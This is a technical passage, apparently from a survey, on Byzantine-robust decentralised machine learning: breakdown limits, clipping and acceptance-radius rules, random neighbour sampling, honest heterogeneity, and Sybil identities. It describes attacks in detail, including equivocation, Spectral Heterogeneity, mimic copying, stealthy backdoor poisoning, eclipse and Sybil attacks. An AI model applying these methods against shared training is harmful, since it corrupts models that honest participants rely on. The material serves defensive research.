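A breakdown point is the number or share of Byzantine peers beyond which a rule's guarantee fails. Counting Byzantine clients is natural when there is a server, but the count is a poor measure of the threat on a sparse graph, where ten attackers scattered across the network do less harm than ten around the only bridge between its halves. Gaucher and colleagues instead use b, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest peer has, and the algebraic connectivity of the honest peers' part of the graph, which measures how well those peers stay connected without the Byzantine ones.

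To calculate it, one makes a table with a row and a column for each honest peer. The diagonal entries are the peers' numbers of honest neighbours, the entry for each linked pair is −1, and all others are 0. The second-smallest eigenvalue of this table is the algebraic connectivity, μ. It is zero if the honest peers fall into separate parts. If all h honest peers have links to each other, μ equals h. For a torus of 36 honest peers it is 1, and for a ring of 64 it is only about 0.01. (For a ring with mixing weights of one third, the spectral gap described earlier is simply μ/3.)

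The main theorem is negative. If μ ≤ 2b, then for any averaging procedure whatsoever there is a graph with these values of μ and b on which it fails the test given at the start of this section. A general guarantee stated in terms of μ and b therefore requires

2b < μ

In a fully connected network, this means more than two thirds of the peers must be honest, the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem. In the 36-peer torus, no such guarantee covers even one Byzantine neighbour per peer.

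The proof uses three groups of equal size. Within a group everyone has a link to everyone else, and each peer also has links to k peers in each of the other groups. One group is entirely Byzantine, but the honest peers don't know which. The argument has two steps:

1. Consider a peer in group A that holds the value x. Group B also reports x, while group C reports y. If C is the lying group, the honest peers already agree on x and the error is zero, so a rule that passes the test must leave x alone. If B is lying, the peer in A sees exactly the same messages, so it must leave x alone in that case too.
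2. Now let A and B be honest, with A holding x and B holding y. The Byzantine group C tells A that it holds x and tells B that it holds y. Each honest group is in the situation of step 1, so neither moves, and they never get closer.

Every honest peer here has k Byzantine neighbours, and the honest part of the graph has μ = 2k, which is the limit. The groups can be arbitrarily large. With groups of 100 and k = 1, each honest peer has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, yet no rule can bring the two honest groups together. An honest majority in each peer's neighbourhood is therefore not enough. Whether the groups can be brought together depends on how many honest links cross the weakest point of the network compared with the Byzantine links there. The attack relies on equivocation, in which C sends A and B different messages, so it would fail if honest peers compared the messages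 they had received.

The theorem doesn't mean that every rule fails on every graph with μ ≤ 2b. A finer measure than μ might justify a stronger guarantee on a particular graph.

#### A rule that comes close to the limit

Gaucher and colleagues also propose CS₊, which clips differences as ClippedGossip does but sets the threshold τ to the 2b-th largest distance between the peer and its neighbours. At most b of the 2b farthest neighbours can be Byzantine, so b or more honest ones are at least τ away. The attackers' combined influence is at most b·τ, which cannot exceed the summed distances of these honest neighbours. When the honest peers agree, τ falls to zero and the attackers lose all influence, which stops the endless drift. With the neighbour values that defeated NNA (1.0, 1.05, 0.9 and the false 1.09), τ is 0.09, and CS₊ moves the peer to 1.01 if each difference has a weight of one fifth.

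They prove that this works if 4b < μ. The table applies their conditions, and those they quote for older rules, to 100 honest peers all linked to each other and to every attacker, so μ is 100.

| Rule | Condition for the guarantee | Attackers covered among 100 honest peers |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any rule | 2b < μ | 49 |
| Clipping by a peer that knows who is honest | 2b < μ | 49 |
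| CS₊ | 4b < μ | 24 |
| NNA, extended to sparse graphs | 8b < μ | 12 |
| IOS, which cuts outliers one by one | 8b·√h ≤ μ | 1 |

The second row is only of theoretical interest, because a peer that knew who was honest would ignore the others. It shows that clipping does not cause the remaining gap. The first version of the paper claimed that a closely related practical rule, CG₊, came within a small additive constant of the limit. The later version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, claims only the factor of two and leaves open whether a practical rule can do better.

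Repeated averaging brings honest peers into agreement, but each exchange lets attackers shift the mean a little. With 100 honest peers and five attackers, all linked, in theory one exchange under CS₊ is guaranteed to remove at least 80% of the honest peers' average squared error. After many exchanges, the bound allows the agreed value to be off by 1.25 times the initial average squared error in the worst case, so peers can agree perfectly but be farther from the truth than when they started. A server avoids this accumulation because it reaches agreement in one step.

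The guarantee for averaging carries over to training if the error varies smoothly with the parameters, and if the randomness of the gradients and the differences between the peers' data are both limited. Each honest peer must also smooth its gradients over time and know an upper limit on b. The models then approach a point where the gradient is small, though differences in data leave an error that more training does not remove (see "Telling honest differences from attacks").

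The basic analysis also assumes that all messages arrive in time, but a Byzantine peer can stall its neighbours by staying silent. Gaucher and colleagues therefore let peers proceed with up to b of the expected messages missing. The missing messages may all come from honest peers, so this doubles the requirement for CS₊ to 8b < μ. Peers often derive the mixing weights from each peer's number of links, so attackers might also lie about theirs to gain influence. With the common formula wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + the larger of the two peers' numbers of links), such a lie gains nothing, because a neighbour never gets more weight than 1 / (1 + the victim's own number of links).

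### Pulling the network apart at its weakest point

The dissensus attack pushes each victim away from its honest neighbours in the current round. Gaucher and colleagues argue that this is short-sighted because most of the resulting disagreement disappears in the next few exchanges. Disagreement persists between two loosely connected halves of the network but vanishes quickly within a tightly connected group. Their attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, concentrates on creating persistent disagreement.

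It uses the eigenvector for μ, called the Fiedler vector, which assigns each peer a number. Splitting the peers by the sign of their numbers usually divides the graph into the two parts with the fewest links between them. The attackers push the two sides in opposite directions. They need to know the graph and the honest peers' models, and they send each victim a different message.

The main test used 26 honest peers learning to recognise digits. They formed two fully connected groups of 13, and each peer was also linked to eight peers in the other group, which gives μ = 16. The researchers varied the number of Byzantine neighbours per honest peer from one to eleven. For each victim and each rule, they searched for the size of false message that caused the largest error. Without this search, a rule that discards outliers could appear to defeat the attack only because the message was badly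 sized.

The Spectral Heterogeneity attack disrupted NNA, ClippedGossip and IOS more than the dissensus attack did, and more than an older attack that hides within the normal spread of the models. NNA failed before the number of attackers reached the theoretical limit, while CS₊ held up well. The training experiments were single runs on small networks, so they are better evidence for the theory's ranking of the rules than for any exact threshold. In further tests on CIFAR-10, the effect on training error did not always carry over to accuracy on new images, so pulling peers' models apart does not necessarily make them less useful.

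Because μ describes the graph that remains without the Byzantine peers, the same network with the same number of attackers can satisfy the condition on μ or violate it, depending on where the attackers are. An honest peer cannot check whether the condition holds, because it would need to know who the attackers are.

### BALANCE and its shrinking acceptance radius

BALANCE asks less of its users. A peer needs to know neither the number of malicious neighbours nor the shape of the network. In round t of T, peer i accepts neighbour j's model only if

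‖ xᵢ − xⱼ ‖ ≤ γ · exp(−κ · t/T) · ‖ xᵢ ‖

Each peer averages the models it accepts and mixes the result with its own model, which has weight α. In the experiments, γ was 0.3, κ was 1 and α was 0.5, so a peer began by accepting models that differed from its own by up to 30% of its own model's size, and ended at 11%. The radius shrinks because honest models should become more alike as training proceeds. Peers reject honest neighbours if the radius shrinks too fast, and accept malicious ones if it starts too wide.

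In the running example, the peer at 1.0 rejects 100 and stays at 1.0. If an attacker sends 1.29 in the first round, the peer accepts it and moves to 1.036. By the last round, the highest value a peer at 1.0 would accept is 1.11, which would move it to 1.014. The drift slows but does not stop, because the radius never reaches zero.

Fang and colleagues prove that every honest peer nevertheless ends up near a good model. For problems with a single best solution, their bound on the remaining error contains this term for the attack:

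2 · γ · G · M · (1 − α) / (m · η)

G and M cap the size of the honest gradients and models, m measures how steeply the error rises away from the best solution, and η is the learning rate. As in the clipping example, the possible damage grows as the learning rate falls. The proof assumes that all peers draw their data from the same source and that the honest peers stay connected to one another if the attackers are removed. For neural networks, which have no single best solution, it shows only that peers approach a point where the gradient is small.

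BALANCE's bound places no limit on the number of attackers, but this is compatible with the breakdown theorem because the bound only limits the harm that neighbours can do and does not prove that having them helps. When everyone's data come from the same source, a peer could approach the best model by training alone, and the bound is smallest at α = 1, where peers ignore each other completely. Neighbours do help in practice, since the worst-off peer misclassified 29% of test digits when everyone trained alone and 10% when they cooperated without attackers.

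The main experiments used 20 peers with ten neighbours each, four of them malicious. The table shows the percentage of test digits that the worst-off honest peer misclassified, averaged over ten runs.

| Rule | No attack | Poisoned input features | Attack on trimming | Attack designed against BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10 | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean | 11 | 49 | 81 | 87 |
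| Median of each parameter | 14 | 45 | 63 | 66 |
| UBAR | 14 | 90 | 14 | 14 |
| Self-centred clipping | 10 | 10 | 91 | 91 |
| BALANCE | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

BALANCE also did well on pictures of clothing, photographs of faces and motion data from 30 smartphone users. It still worked when each peer had a 20% chance of dropping out of any round, although such dropouts made most other rules far more vulnerable. On the digits, BALANCE withstood an attack tailored to it even when 80% of the peers were malicious. Attacks did more damage when peers chose among the older rules at random than when they all used the same one, which is a risk in open networks, where nobody can enforce a common rule.

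Some of the comparisons may be unreliable. The clipping rule in the table is meant to be ClippedGossip, which limits the difference between a neighbour's model and the participant's own. Fang and colleagues instead describe a rule that limits the size of the neighbour's whole model, which is much less strict. If they tested the rule as they describe it, its 91% error is weak evidence of how ClippedGossip performs.

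The backdoor test was also easy. BALANCE kept the backdoor's success rate on the digits at 1%, but the same attack against plain averaging raised the error on ordinary images to 90%, so the malicious models must have been very different from honest ones. A real attacker would avoid such a difference. In the 2026 backdoor experiments by Gabrielli and Tolomei, the malicious peers trained normally on partly poisoned images, which tends to keep a model close to the honest ones, so a filter based on distance alone has little to reject. Gabrielli and Tolomei choose the attackers' positions with a score that assumes plain averaging, but they report that these positions remain effective when honest peers use a robust rule.

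### Choosing new neighbours in every round

By the breakdown theorem, if a fixed share of all peers is malicious and they can all connect to one victim, that victim needs a number of honest neighbours that grows with the whole network, which is difficult to provide in a sparse network. Many robust methods therefore let every peer communicate with every other, which takes about n² messages per round for n peers. LEARN, one of the rules that Fang and colleagues tested, assumes such a network and also exchanges updates more times per round as training goes on, reaching ten exchanges per round by round 1,000.

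*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) proposes RPEL, a method without fixed neighbours. In every round, each honest peer requests models from s randomly chosen peers and combines them with a robust rule such as NNA. Because peers request models rather than accept unsolicited ones, an attacker can send false updates only to the peers that ask it in that round. The communication graph also changes every round, so an attacker gains nothing from a particular position in it.

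The number of malicious peers in each random sample varies, so s must be large enough that no honest peer has an unlucky draw in any round. El Mrini and colleagues prove that the following sample size suffices:

s ≥ max{ 1/(½ − q)², 3/q } · ln( 4·T·h / (1 − p) ) + 2

q is the malicious share of all peers, T the number of rounds, h the number of honest peers, and p the probability with which the guarantee should hold. (The product before the 2 is rounded up.) The size of the network enters only through the logarithm, so the total number of messages grows as n·log n instead of n².

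The reduction in requests is large only in large networks. With 20% malicious peers, 1,000 rounds and a 99% guarantee, the formula gives 296 requests per peer in a network of 1,000, compared with 999 if every peer contacts every other. In a network of 100,000 it gives 365 instead of 99,999. These figures are conservative, and smaller samples may be enough in practice. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with up to 20% malicious peers, RPEL came close to the accuracy of methods in which all peers exchange models with each other. It was also more robust than fixed graphs that used the same amount of communication.

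The proof relies on the usual assumptions that the loss is smooth and that gradient noise and differences in data are limited. All peers must also keep to the same rounds, and the robust rule must be accurate enough for each exchange to reduce disagreement among honest peers. Most importantly, every honest peer must be able to draw a fair random sample from all participants, which requires a reliable list of participants on which nobody appears under many names.

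## Telling honest differences from attacks

The rules in the previous section treat a model as suspicious if it is far from the others. But honest peers' models can also be far apart, because the peers differ in their data, speed, hardware and software. Researchers call these honest differences heterogeneity. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns that a robust rule may reject useful updates from an unusual participant, or accept a malicious update because the honest ones are so scattered that it does not stand out.

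### Why honest peers look like outliers

The most obvious reason honest updates differ is that peers hold different data. A peer whose photographs mostly show cats sends updates that push the model towards answering "cat". *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neighbour can mistake such an update for a backdoor aimed at that answer. A peer with more data may also take more training steps between exchanges, which moves its model farther from the others.

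A slow peer may send a gradient for a model that the others have already improved. Suppose the model has one parameter, x, and the error is x²/2, so the gradient is x. Peers whose copy has reached x = 1 send a gradient of 1, while a slow peer whose copy is still at x = 4 sends 4. The slow peer has the same data as the others and has made no mistake, but its gradient is four times as large. If its message never arrives, the others cannot tell whether its connection failed or it refused to answer.

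Peers may also run different versions of a model. The distance between two models is weak evidence of honesty or dishonesty if they started from different parameters, as in the digit-recognition experiment by McMahan and colleagues. If the versions have different numbers of layers, peers cannot compare them parameter by parameter and have to compare the models' answers instead. Even identical models and data give slightly different results on different processors (see "Checking that a stranger did the assigned work").

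### Two cases that no rule can tell apart

Suppose ten peers each report one number, and a rule should return the mean of the honest peers' numbers. Eight report 0 and two report 5.

1. Honest peers can have very different data, so all ten reports may be honest. The correct mean is then (8 · 0 + 2 · 5) / 10 = 1.
2. A malicious peer can send anything, including exactly what an honest peer with unusual data would send. The two 5s may therefore be false, and the correct mean is then 0.
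3. The rule sees only the reports and knows nothing else about who is honest. The reports are the same in both cases, so its answer must be the same too.
4. No number is less than 0.5 away from both 0 and 1, so any rule errs by at least 0.5 in one of the cases.

The ten reports have a median of 0 and a mean of 1. If all the peers are honest, the mean is correct and the median is off by 1. If the unusual reports are malicious, the reverse is true. Collecting more reports in later rounds does not help, because malicious peers can keep imitating honest peers with unusual data.

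More generally, let a share δ of the peers report D while the rest report 0. The two possible means are δD and 0, so the error is at least δD/2. If everyone is honest, the variance of the reports is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)D². Expressed in terms of this variance, the limit is

error² ≥ δ · ζ² / (4 · (1 − δ))

For the ten peers, δ is 0.2 and ζ² is 4, which gives 0.25, or an error of 0.5 as before.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove the corresponding result for training. For any algorithm, there are situations in which the final model x satisfies

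‖ ∇f(x) ‖² ≥ δ · ζ² / 4

Here f is the honest participants' average error, and its gradient ∇f is zero at the best model. The Byzantine share is δ, and ζ² is an upper limit on the variance between honest participants' gradients. The bound does not depend on how long training lasts.

The theorem describes the worst case, so a given attack on a given network may do less harm. It assumes that nobody has outside information about who is honest, that every honest participant counts equally, and that honest gradients may still differ by up to ζ² at the end of training. Karimireddy and colleagues studied training with a server, but the limit also holds without one, because a server with access to everyone's data could simulate the gossip network. The guarantee for RPEL, the method with randomly chosen neighbours, contains a similar term. El Mrini and colleagues show that the squared gradient may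 retain an error proportional to G² · (b̂ + 1) / (s + 1), where b̂ is the largest number of attackers they expect in any sample of s peers, and G² is an upper limit on the variance between honest gradients.

The limit can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit everyone's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero as the model approaches the best parameters, which makes a false one conspicuous. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum if the Byzantine share is small enough, and they consider this case typical of realistic settings. A perfect fit is less plausible when honest peers disagree about the right answer to the same question. Large language models usually see most of their training text only once and do not fit it perfectly, so they probably benefit less too.

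### Attackers who hide among honest differences

Some robust rules fail on uneven data even when nobody attacks. If 51 peers hold +1 and 50 hold −1, the mean is almost 0 but the median is +1. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the data differed between clients. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but taking the median of each parameter reached only 80.4%, which corresponds to learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest.

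Their "mimic" attack exploits this weakness by having all the malicious clients copy the updates of one honest client. Each copy is a normal update, so no inspection can single it out, but the copied client's data count several times. A gossiping attacker can do the same to its neighbours, much as in the echo attack.

The table shows the percentage of digits classified correctly when five of 25 clients carried out this attack. Krum selects the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result from an earlier estimate. The last column adds bucketing, a remedy described below.

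| Rule | Even data | Uneven data | Uneven data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median of each parameter | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

With uneven data and no bucketing, all four robust rules did worse than plain averaging, three of them by a wide margin. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* reports a similar reversal in gossip training. Ten peers each held images of a different digit, and one of them mislabelled its images. On one of the two graphs tested, a plain weighted average was clearly more accurate than five robust rules, including trimming and ClippedGossip. A peer that discards its most unusual neighbour may be discarding the only one with images of a particular digit.

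Averaging did well here partly because the attacker only changed labels and otherwise followed the protocol, which kept its gradients within a limited distance of the honest ones. Averaging still has no protection against a peer that sends arbitrary numbers. Operators of a network with very uneven data therefore have to decide which kind of attack concerns them more.

### Mixing updates before filtering them

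Bucketing makes honest updates look more alike. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. If there are many clients, half with an update of +1 and half with −1, about half of all random pairs contain one of each and average to 0. The median of the pair averages is then 0, which is the true mean.

Bucketing averages updates in groups of s before aggregating them. This divides the variance between honest inputs by s, but it can multiply the malicious share by s, because one malicious update corrupts its whole group's average. If two of ten clients are malicious, pairing can corrupt two of the five averages, raising the malicious share from 20% to 40%. Karimireddy and colleagues found that groups of two were good enough in their experiments.

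*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that bucketing depends on luck. In some rounds, similar updates land in the same groups and nothing gets mixed, which gives attackers their best opportunity. The paper recommends nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. Here n is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers to tolerate. In the paper's experiments, this method consistently estimated the true average better than bucketing.

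Even so, mixing makes unusual peers look ordinary partly by diluting their reports. With the ten reports from above and f = 2, mixing averages each 0 with other 0s, which leaves it at 0. It averages each 5 with the other 5 and six 0s, which gives 1.25. The mean of the results is 0.25, although the right answer is 1 if the two unusual peers are honest.

Momentum reduces another kind of scatter, the random differences between one batch of examples and the next. Each peer sends a running average of its gradients:

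m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · g(t)

With β = 0.9, this averages over about ten steps, which reduces the noise that attackers can hide in. But each peer has to store another vector as large as the model. Averaging does not remove lasting differences between the peers' data, because they affect every step in the same way.

### Using information from outside the updates

The two-case argument assumes that a rule can use only the updates, so other evidence can help, such as a small set of examples that everyone trusts. *FUSE* (2026) uses such a set in a form of federated learning that enlarges the updates of clients with high error so that the model serves them better. The size of an update then no longer shows whether it is malicious. The method rejected between 0 and 9.7% of the honest updates from high-error clients. Its accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points above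 that of the strongest rival on each benchmark. Strangers without a server would first have to agree on who supplies the trusted examples, and the examples can help show that a rare group's updates are honest only if they include that group.

When the training data are not private, organisers can avoid much of the problem by giving every peer a random share of the same dataset. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier work solved the problem of uneven data for settings where a server holds the whole dataset, typically volunteer computing. Strangers training a language model on public text could do this, but someone would still have to check that they used the text they were given.

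Neighbours can also test an update on their own data and compare the results. In ARGUS, Biswas and colleagues' method, a peer that receives an image classifier searches for a small patch that makes the classifier mislabel the peer's own pictures. If the peer finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. The patches will be similar if the model has a real backdoor, because every neighbour is reconstructing the same trigger, but different and random-looking if the model is honest and was just trained on skewed data.

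The peer rejects the update only if at least κ other neighbours report a similar patch, and it permanently cuts off senders whose updates keep failing the test. To prevent attackers from framing an honest peer, κ must exceed the number of attackers expected among those neighbours. Each peer also needs at least κ + 1 honest neighbours.

Across three image datasets and several degrees of unevenness in the data, ARGUS cut the success rate of backdoors from over 70% to below 7%. Its accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that of a hypothetical defence that knows who the attackers are. Peers that searched for patches without consulting each other also stopped most backdoors, but they rejected so many honest updates that accuracy suffered badly as the data became more uneven. The design assumes that all attackers use the same trigger, so an attacker who planted different backdoors with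 different neighbours could weaken the comparison.

Peers can also give up the goal of a single model for everybody. In personalised learning, each peer keeps its own model and accepts a penalty for departing from a common one. It minimises

own error + (λ/2) · ‖ own model − common model ‖²

If a peer's error is (x − 5)²/2 and the common model is at 0, the best compromise is 5 / (1 + λ), which is 4 when λ is 0.25 and 2.5 when λ is 1. A small λ lets an unusual peer keep what suits its data, but the peer then learns less from the others. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) show that finding the common model is still the same robust training problem, with a modified error for each peer.

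### When honest messages arrive late

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also allow the attacker to delay any honest message for any finite time. If f of n peers are Byzantine, a peer can wait for only n − f messages, and the missing ones may all be honest, as in the stalling problem in the previous section. With ten peers and three attackers, a peer may have to act on seven messages, three of them false. With nine peers and three attackers, three of the six messages could be false, leaving no honest majority. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no method works if n ≤ 3f.

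Training can be reduced to a simpler task called averaging agreement. The honest peers must bring their vectors as close together as required, while moving the mean by no more than C times the largest initial distance between any two of those vectors. A method that achieves this can train a model whose gradient is at most about C · K, where K is the largest difference between two honest peers' gradients at the same parameters. The possible error therefore grows in proportion to how uneven the data is across honest peers.

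They offer two methods for LEARN, the fully connected algorithm from the previous section. The first averages the most tightly clustered group of messages. The second makes sure each Byzantine peer sends everyone the same vector, then trims the extremes. The table applies their formulas to 100 peers, ten of them Byzantine.

| Method | Peers required | Guaranteed C |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the tightest cluster | n ≥ 6f + 1 | 0.69 |
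| Consistent messages, then trimming | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 4.2 |
| Theoretical limit for any method | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 0.22 |

The first method guarantees a much smaller error, but it tolerates only half as many attackers and its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of messages. If all messages arrived on time, the first method would need only 4f + 1 peers and the second only 2f + 1. The theoretical limit on C would also fall to 0.11, which means that delays can double the unavoidable error.

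In tests on even data with ten peers and protection against one attacker, the first method slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7, and the second by slightly more than ten. Uneven data doubled the second method's slowdown, because peers then have to agree on their gradients as well as their models.

### A hospital with unusual patients

Suppose a hospital treats many patients with a disease that its partners never see. Its updates differ from theirs for a good reason, but an attacker could send identical updates. The partners cannot test the updates on their own patients, because none of those patients has the disease. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that filtering outliers may discard minorities, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024),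 Touat and colleagues showed that standard robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured this on real medical data, using a server and simple linear models. In one dataset, four hospitals predict heart disease, with 199 training patients in Cleveland, 172 in Hungary, 85 at a US veterans' hospital and 30 in Switzerland. The Swiss updates were the farthest from the rest. Although nobody was attacking, the median gave Switzerland only 49% of an equal share of influence. When the median weighted hospitals by their number of patients, Switzerland had no influence. With that weighting, accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under weighted averaging.

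Discounting an unusual hospital does not always make the model worse. Without weights, the worst-served hospital did better under the median (69.8%) than under plain averaging (66.6%). The discounted participant can also be large. Among six centres with skin images, the largest held 53% of the training images, but the median gave it less than half of an equal share because its updates were unusually distant.

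In the heart data, the median also made a stealthy attack more harmful. The attacker sent values one standard deviation from the honest average, well within the normal spread. This barely affected the worst-off honest hospital under plain averaging, but that hospital lost 9.5 percentage points under the median.

Malkani also removed hospitals one at a time to separate the harm done by an attack from the harm of losing honest data. Under the median rule, accuracy fell by 19.1 points when Cleveland was removed, and by about the same amount when Cleveland stayed and attacked. Rejecting an honest Cleveland by mistake would therefore do roughly as much damage as the attack the rule is meant to stop.

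Mixing updates is hardly possible with so few participants. Bucketing cannot protect four hospitals against even one attacker, and with six hospitals it leaves only three groups to compare. Hospitals that know each other can instead let an auditor see the patient records behind an unusual update. An anonymous peer with private data usually has no comparable way to show that its data are real.

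## Fake identities, coalitions and agreement among strangers

Most averaging rules for gossip training are meant to withstand a limited number of malicious peers, for example fewer than a third of the total. But peers can only count names, and on an open network a name is usually a cryptographic key, which anybody can generate in any quantity. In a Sybil attack, one party takes part under many names. If twenty honest peers train together and a single attacker joins under thirty names, 60% of the names are malicious, and any rule that needs an honest majority fails. Banning a name achieves little if its owner can return under another. Two names can even be enough to defeat the cryptography that hides individual updates (see "Why hiding updates and inspecting them conflict").

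### Why strangers cannot limit identities by themselves

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that without a trusted authority, a large network has no practical way to prevent one participant from posing as many. In his model, participants know each other only through messages. With no authority, they can test a newcomer themselves or accept the word of participants they have already admitted.

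A test has to demand something that one machine could not do for two names at once. Douceur considers three kinds of demand: answering within a short time, storing a large amount of random data, and solving a puzzle. For the puzzle, the tester picks a random number y, and the newcomer must find x and z such that

hash(x, y, z) ends in n zeros

A hash function turns any input into a short string of binary digits that nobody can predict without calculating it, so the newcomer has to find an answer by trial and error. Each additional zero required doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes only one calculation.

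Douceur proves four limits on what tests and vouching can achieve:

1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest admissible participant can pass as ρ participants.
2. If a peer tests names one after another, an attacker can pass any number of tests, because its machine is free again after each one.
3. If q vouchers are enough for admission, q attackers can vouch for as many fake names as they like.
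4. If h honest peers run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can obtain h/q names (rounded down). It passes the tests of one group of q peers under one name, then those of the next group under another. With 100 honest peers and five vouchers, that makes 20 names.

If every attacker can hold g names, a system that tolerates a share φ of malicious names tolerates only a share φ/g of malicious parties. If g is 5, for example, a rule that works when up to a third of all names are malicious can handle at most one malicious party in fifteen.

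Identities would be secure without an authority if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone at the same time, and each newcomer needed more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Equal resources are especially unlikely in decentralised training. A project that welcomes home computers must set a test that a home computer can pass, and the owner of a data centre can pass the same test thousands of times. Tests are still useful because an attacker's budget limits how many fake identities can pass them.

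Some systems without a server still depend on an authority. A network that admits one peer per internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses, and one that checks keys built into hardware relies on the manufacturer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification by a trusted authority was the most common proposal and the only one that could eliminate the attack. The authority would have to ensure that nobody gets two certificates, for instance by checking passports, and this would exclude anonymous volunteers.

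### What admission rules cost honest newcomers

Open networks limit fake identities by making identities hard to obtain or replace. The main options are to require an invitation from a member, proof of work (computation that others can check), a stake (a deposit that a misbehaving peer loses) or a reputation earned over time.

| Rule | What an honest newcomer pays | How an excluded attacker returns |
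|---|---|---|
| Invitation | It must know a member | It finds another sponsor or an accomplice inside |
| Proof of work | Computing time, which is hardest on slow machines | It repeats the work |
| Stake | A deposit, which a fault or false charge might cost it | It pays again |
| Reputation | A period with little influence | It builds up a new name, perhaps in advance |

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) object in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* that invitations and other hurdles slow adoption. This matters because training can run in the background on many people's devices, and few of those people would take much trouble to join. Invitations are better suited to groups whose members already know each other.

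Stakes and proof of work still let a wealthy attacker buy many names. A network can remove the benefit of splitting up by weighting each peer by its deposit or its computing power instead of counting names. A hundred names with one unit each then have the same influence as one name with a hundred units. But honest peers with few resources then count for little, and an attacker with enough resources can dominate openly. A deposit also deters only misconduct that others can prove, which is difficult when an update is merely unusual. (For payments and penalties in existing networks, see "What training runs open to strangers rely on".)

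Reputation systems have to decide how far to trust a stranger at the start. Bouhaddi and Adi (2025), in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, give every neighbour the highest reputation, 1, and update it in each round:

new reputation = 0.7 · old reputation + 0.3 · score

The score is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the neighbour agrees with the others. If an attacker scores 0 for five rounds, its reputation falls to 0.17, but in an open network it could return under a new name with a reputation of 1. Starting everyone at 0 would remove this advantage, but an honest newcomer would then need five perfect rounds to reach 0.8, the level at which the method treats a neighbour as trusted. A patient attacker could do the same and then misbehave.

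### How a global minority becomes a local majority

Even when every participant has exactly one name, malicious peers can outnumber honest ones around a particular victim. Suppose 20% of the peers in a large network are malicious and each peer has four randomly chosen neighbours. The probability that at least two of the four are malicious is

1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 · 0.2 · 0.8³ = 0.18

For 18% of honest peers, then, at least half the neighbours are malicious. That is too many for trimming. More neighbours make such bad luck rarer:

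| Neighbours per peer | Honest peers with at least half their neighbours malicious | Expected number among 800 honest peers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 145 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 26 |
| 20 | 0.26% | 2 |
| 30 | 0.02% | 0.2 |

These figures assume that each peer keeps the same neighbours. If peers instead draw twenty new neighbours in each of 1,000 rounds, an honest peer has a 93% chance of facing ten or more malicious neighbours in at least one round.

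El Mrini and colleagues designed RPEL, in which each peer draws new neighbours every round, to handle the worst draw that any honest peer is likely to get during the whole run. In one experiment, ten of 100 peers were malicious and each peer sampled 15 others. A sample contained 1.5 malicious peers on average, but over 200 rounds the researchers had to allow for a sample with seven. Counting the peer's own model, seven of 16 models, or 44%, would then come from malicious peers. With more than ten attackers, the robust rule would no longer have had a reliable honest majority. In a simulation of 100,000 peers, again with 10% malicious, sampling 30 was enough to keep an honest majority around every honest peer for 200 rounds, which is far fewer than their proof requires.

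Attackers who can choose their neighbours can surround far more honest peers than attackers whose links are random. In a network of 1,000 peers with four links each, 200 malicious peers have 800 links between them, enough to take all four links of 200 honest peers, a quarter of the honest peers. With random links, they would surround only about one. Completely surrounding a victim is called an eclipse attack, and no averaging rule can help the victim, because every message it receives comes from the attackers.

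Fake names undermine random sampling too. If the ten attackers in the 100-peer experiment registered ten names each, the list would contain 100 malicious names and 90 honest ones. A random sample of 15 would then include about eight malicious names on average.

### Coalitions and lookalikes

Attackers around the same victim can also make one another look honest. A peer using Bouhaddi and Adi's reputation scores compares each neighbour's model with the median of all the models it receives. Suppose five neighbours send values near 1. If one of them switches to 5, it stands out, but if three do, the median becomes 5 and the two honest neighbours stand out instead.

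In one experiment, 50 peers with an average of four neighbours each learned to recognise digits over 200 rounds. Using only reputation scores, the target peer detected a single attacker more than 65% of the time. The detection rate fell to 42% when 40% of the target's neighbours formed a coalition, and to 18% when all of them did.

The full method adds an alarm that triggers when the neighbours' models agree unusually closely, more than 60% of the neighbours have a reputation of at least 0.8, and the target's error on its own data is still high. The target then gives its own model 95% of the weight for ten rounds. This raised the detection rate above 90% in every scenario, including one in which attackers came and went.

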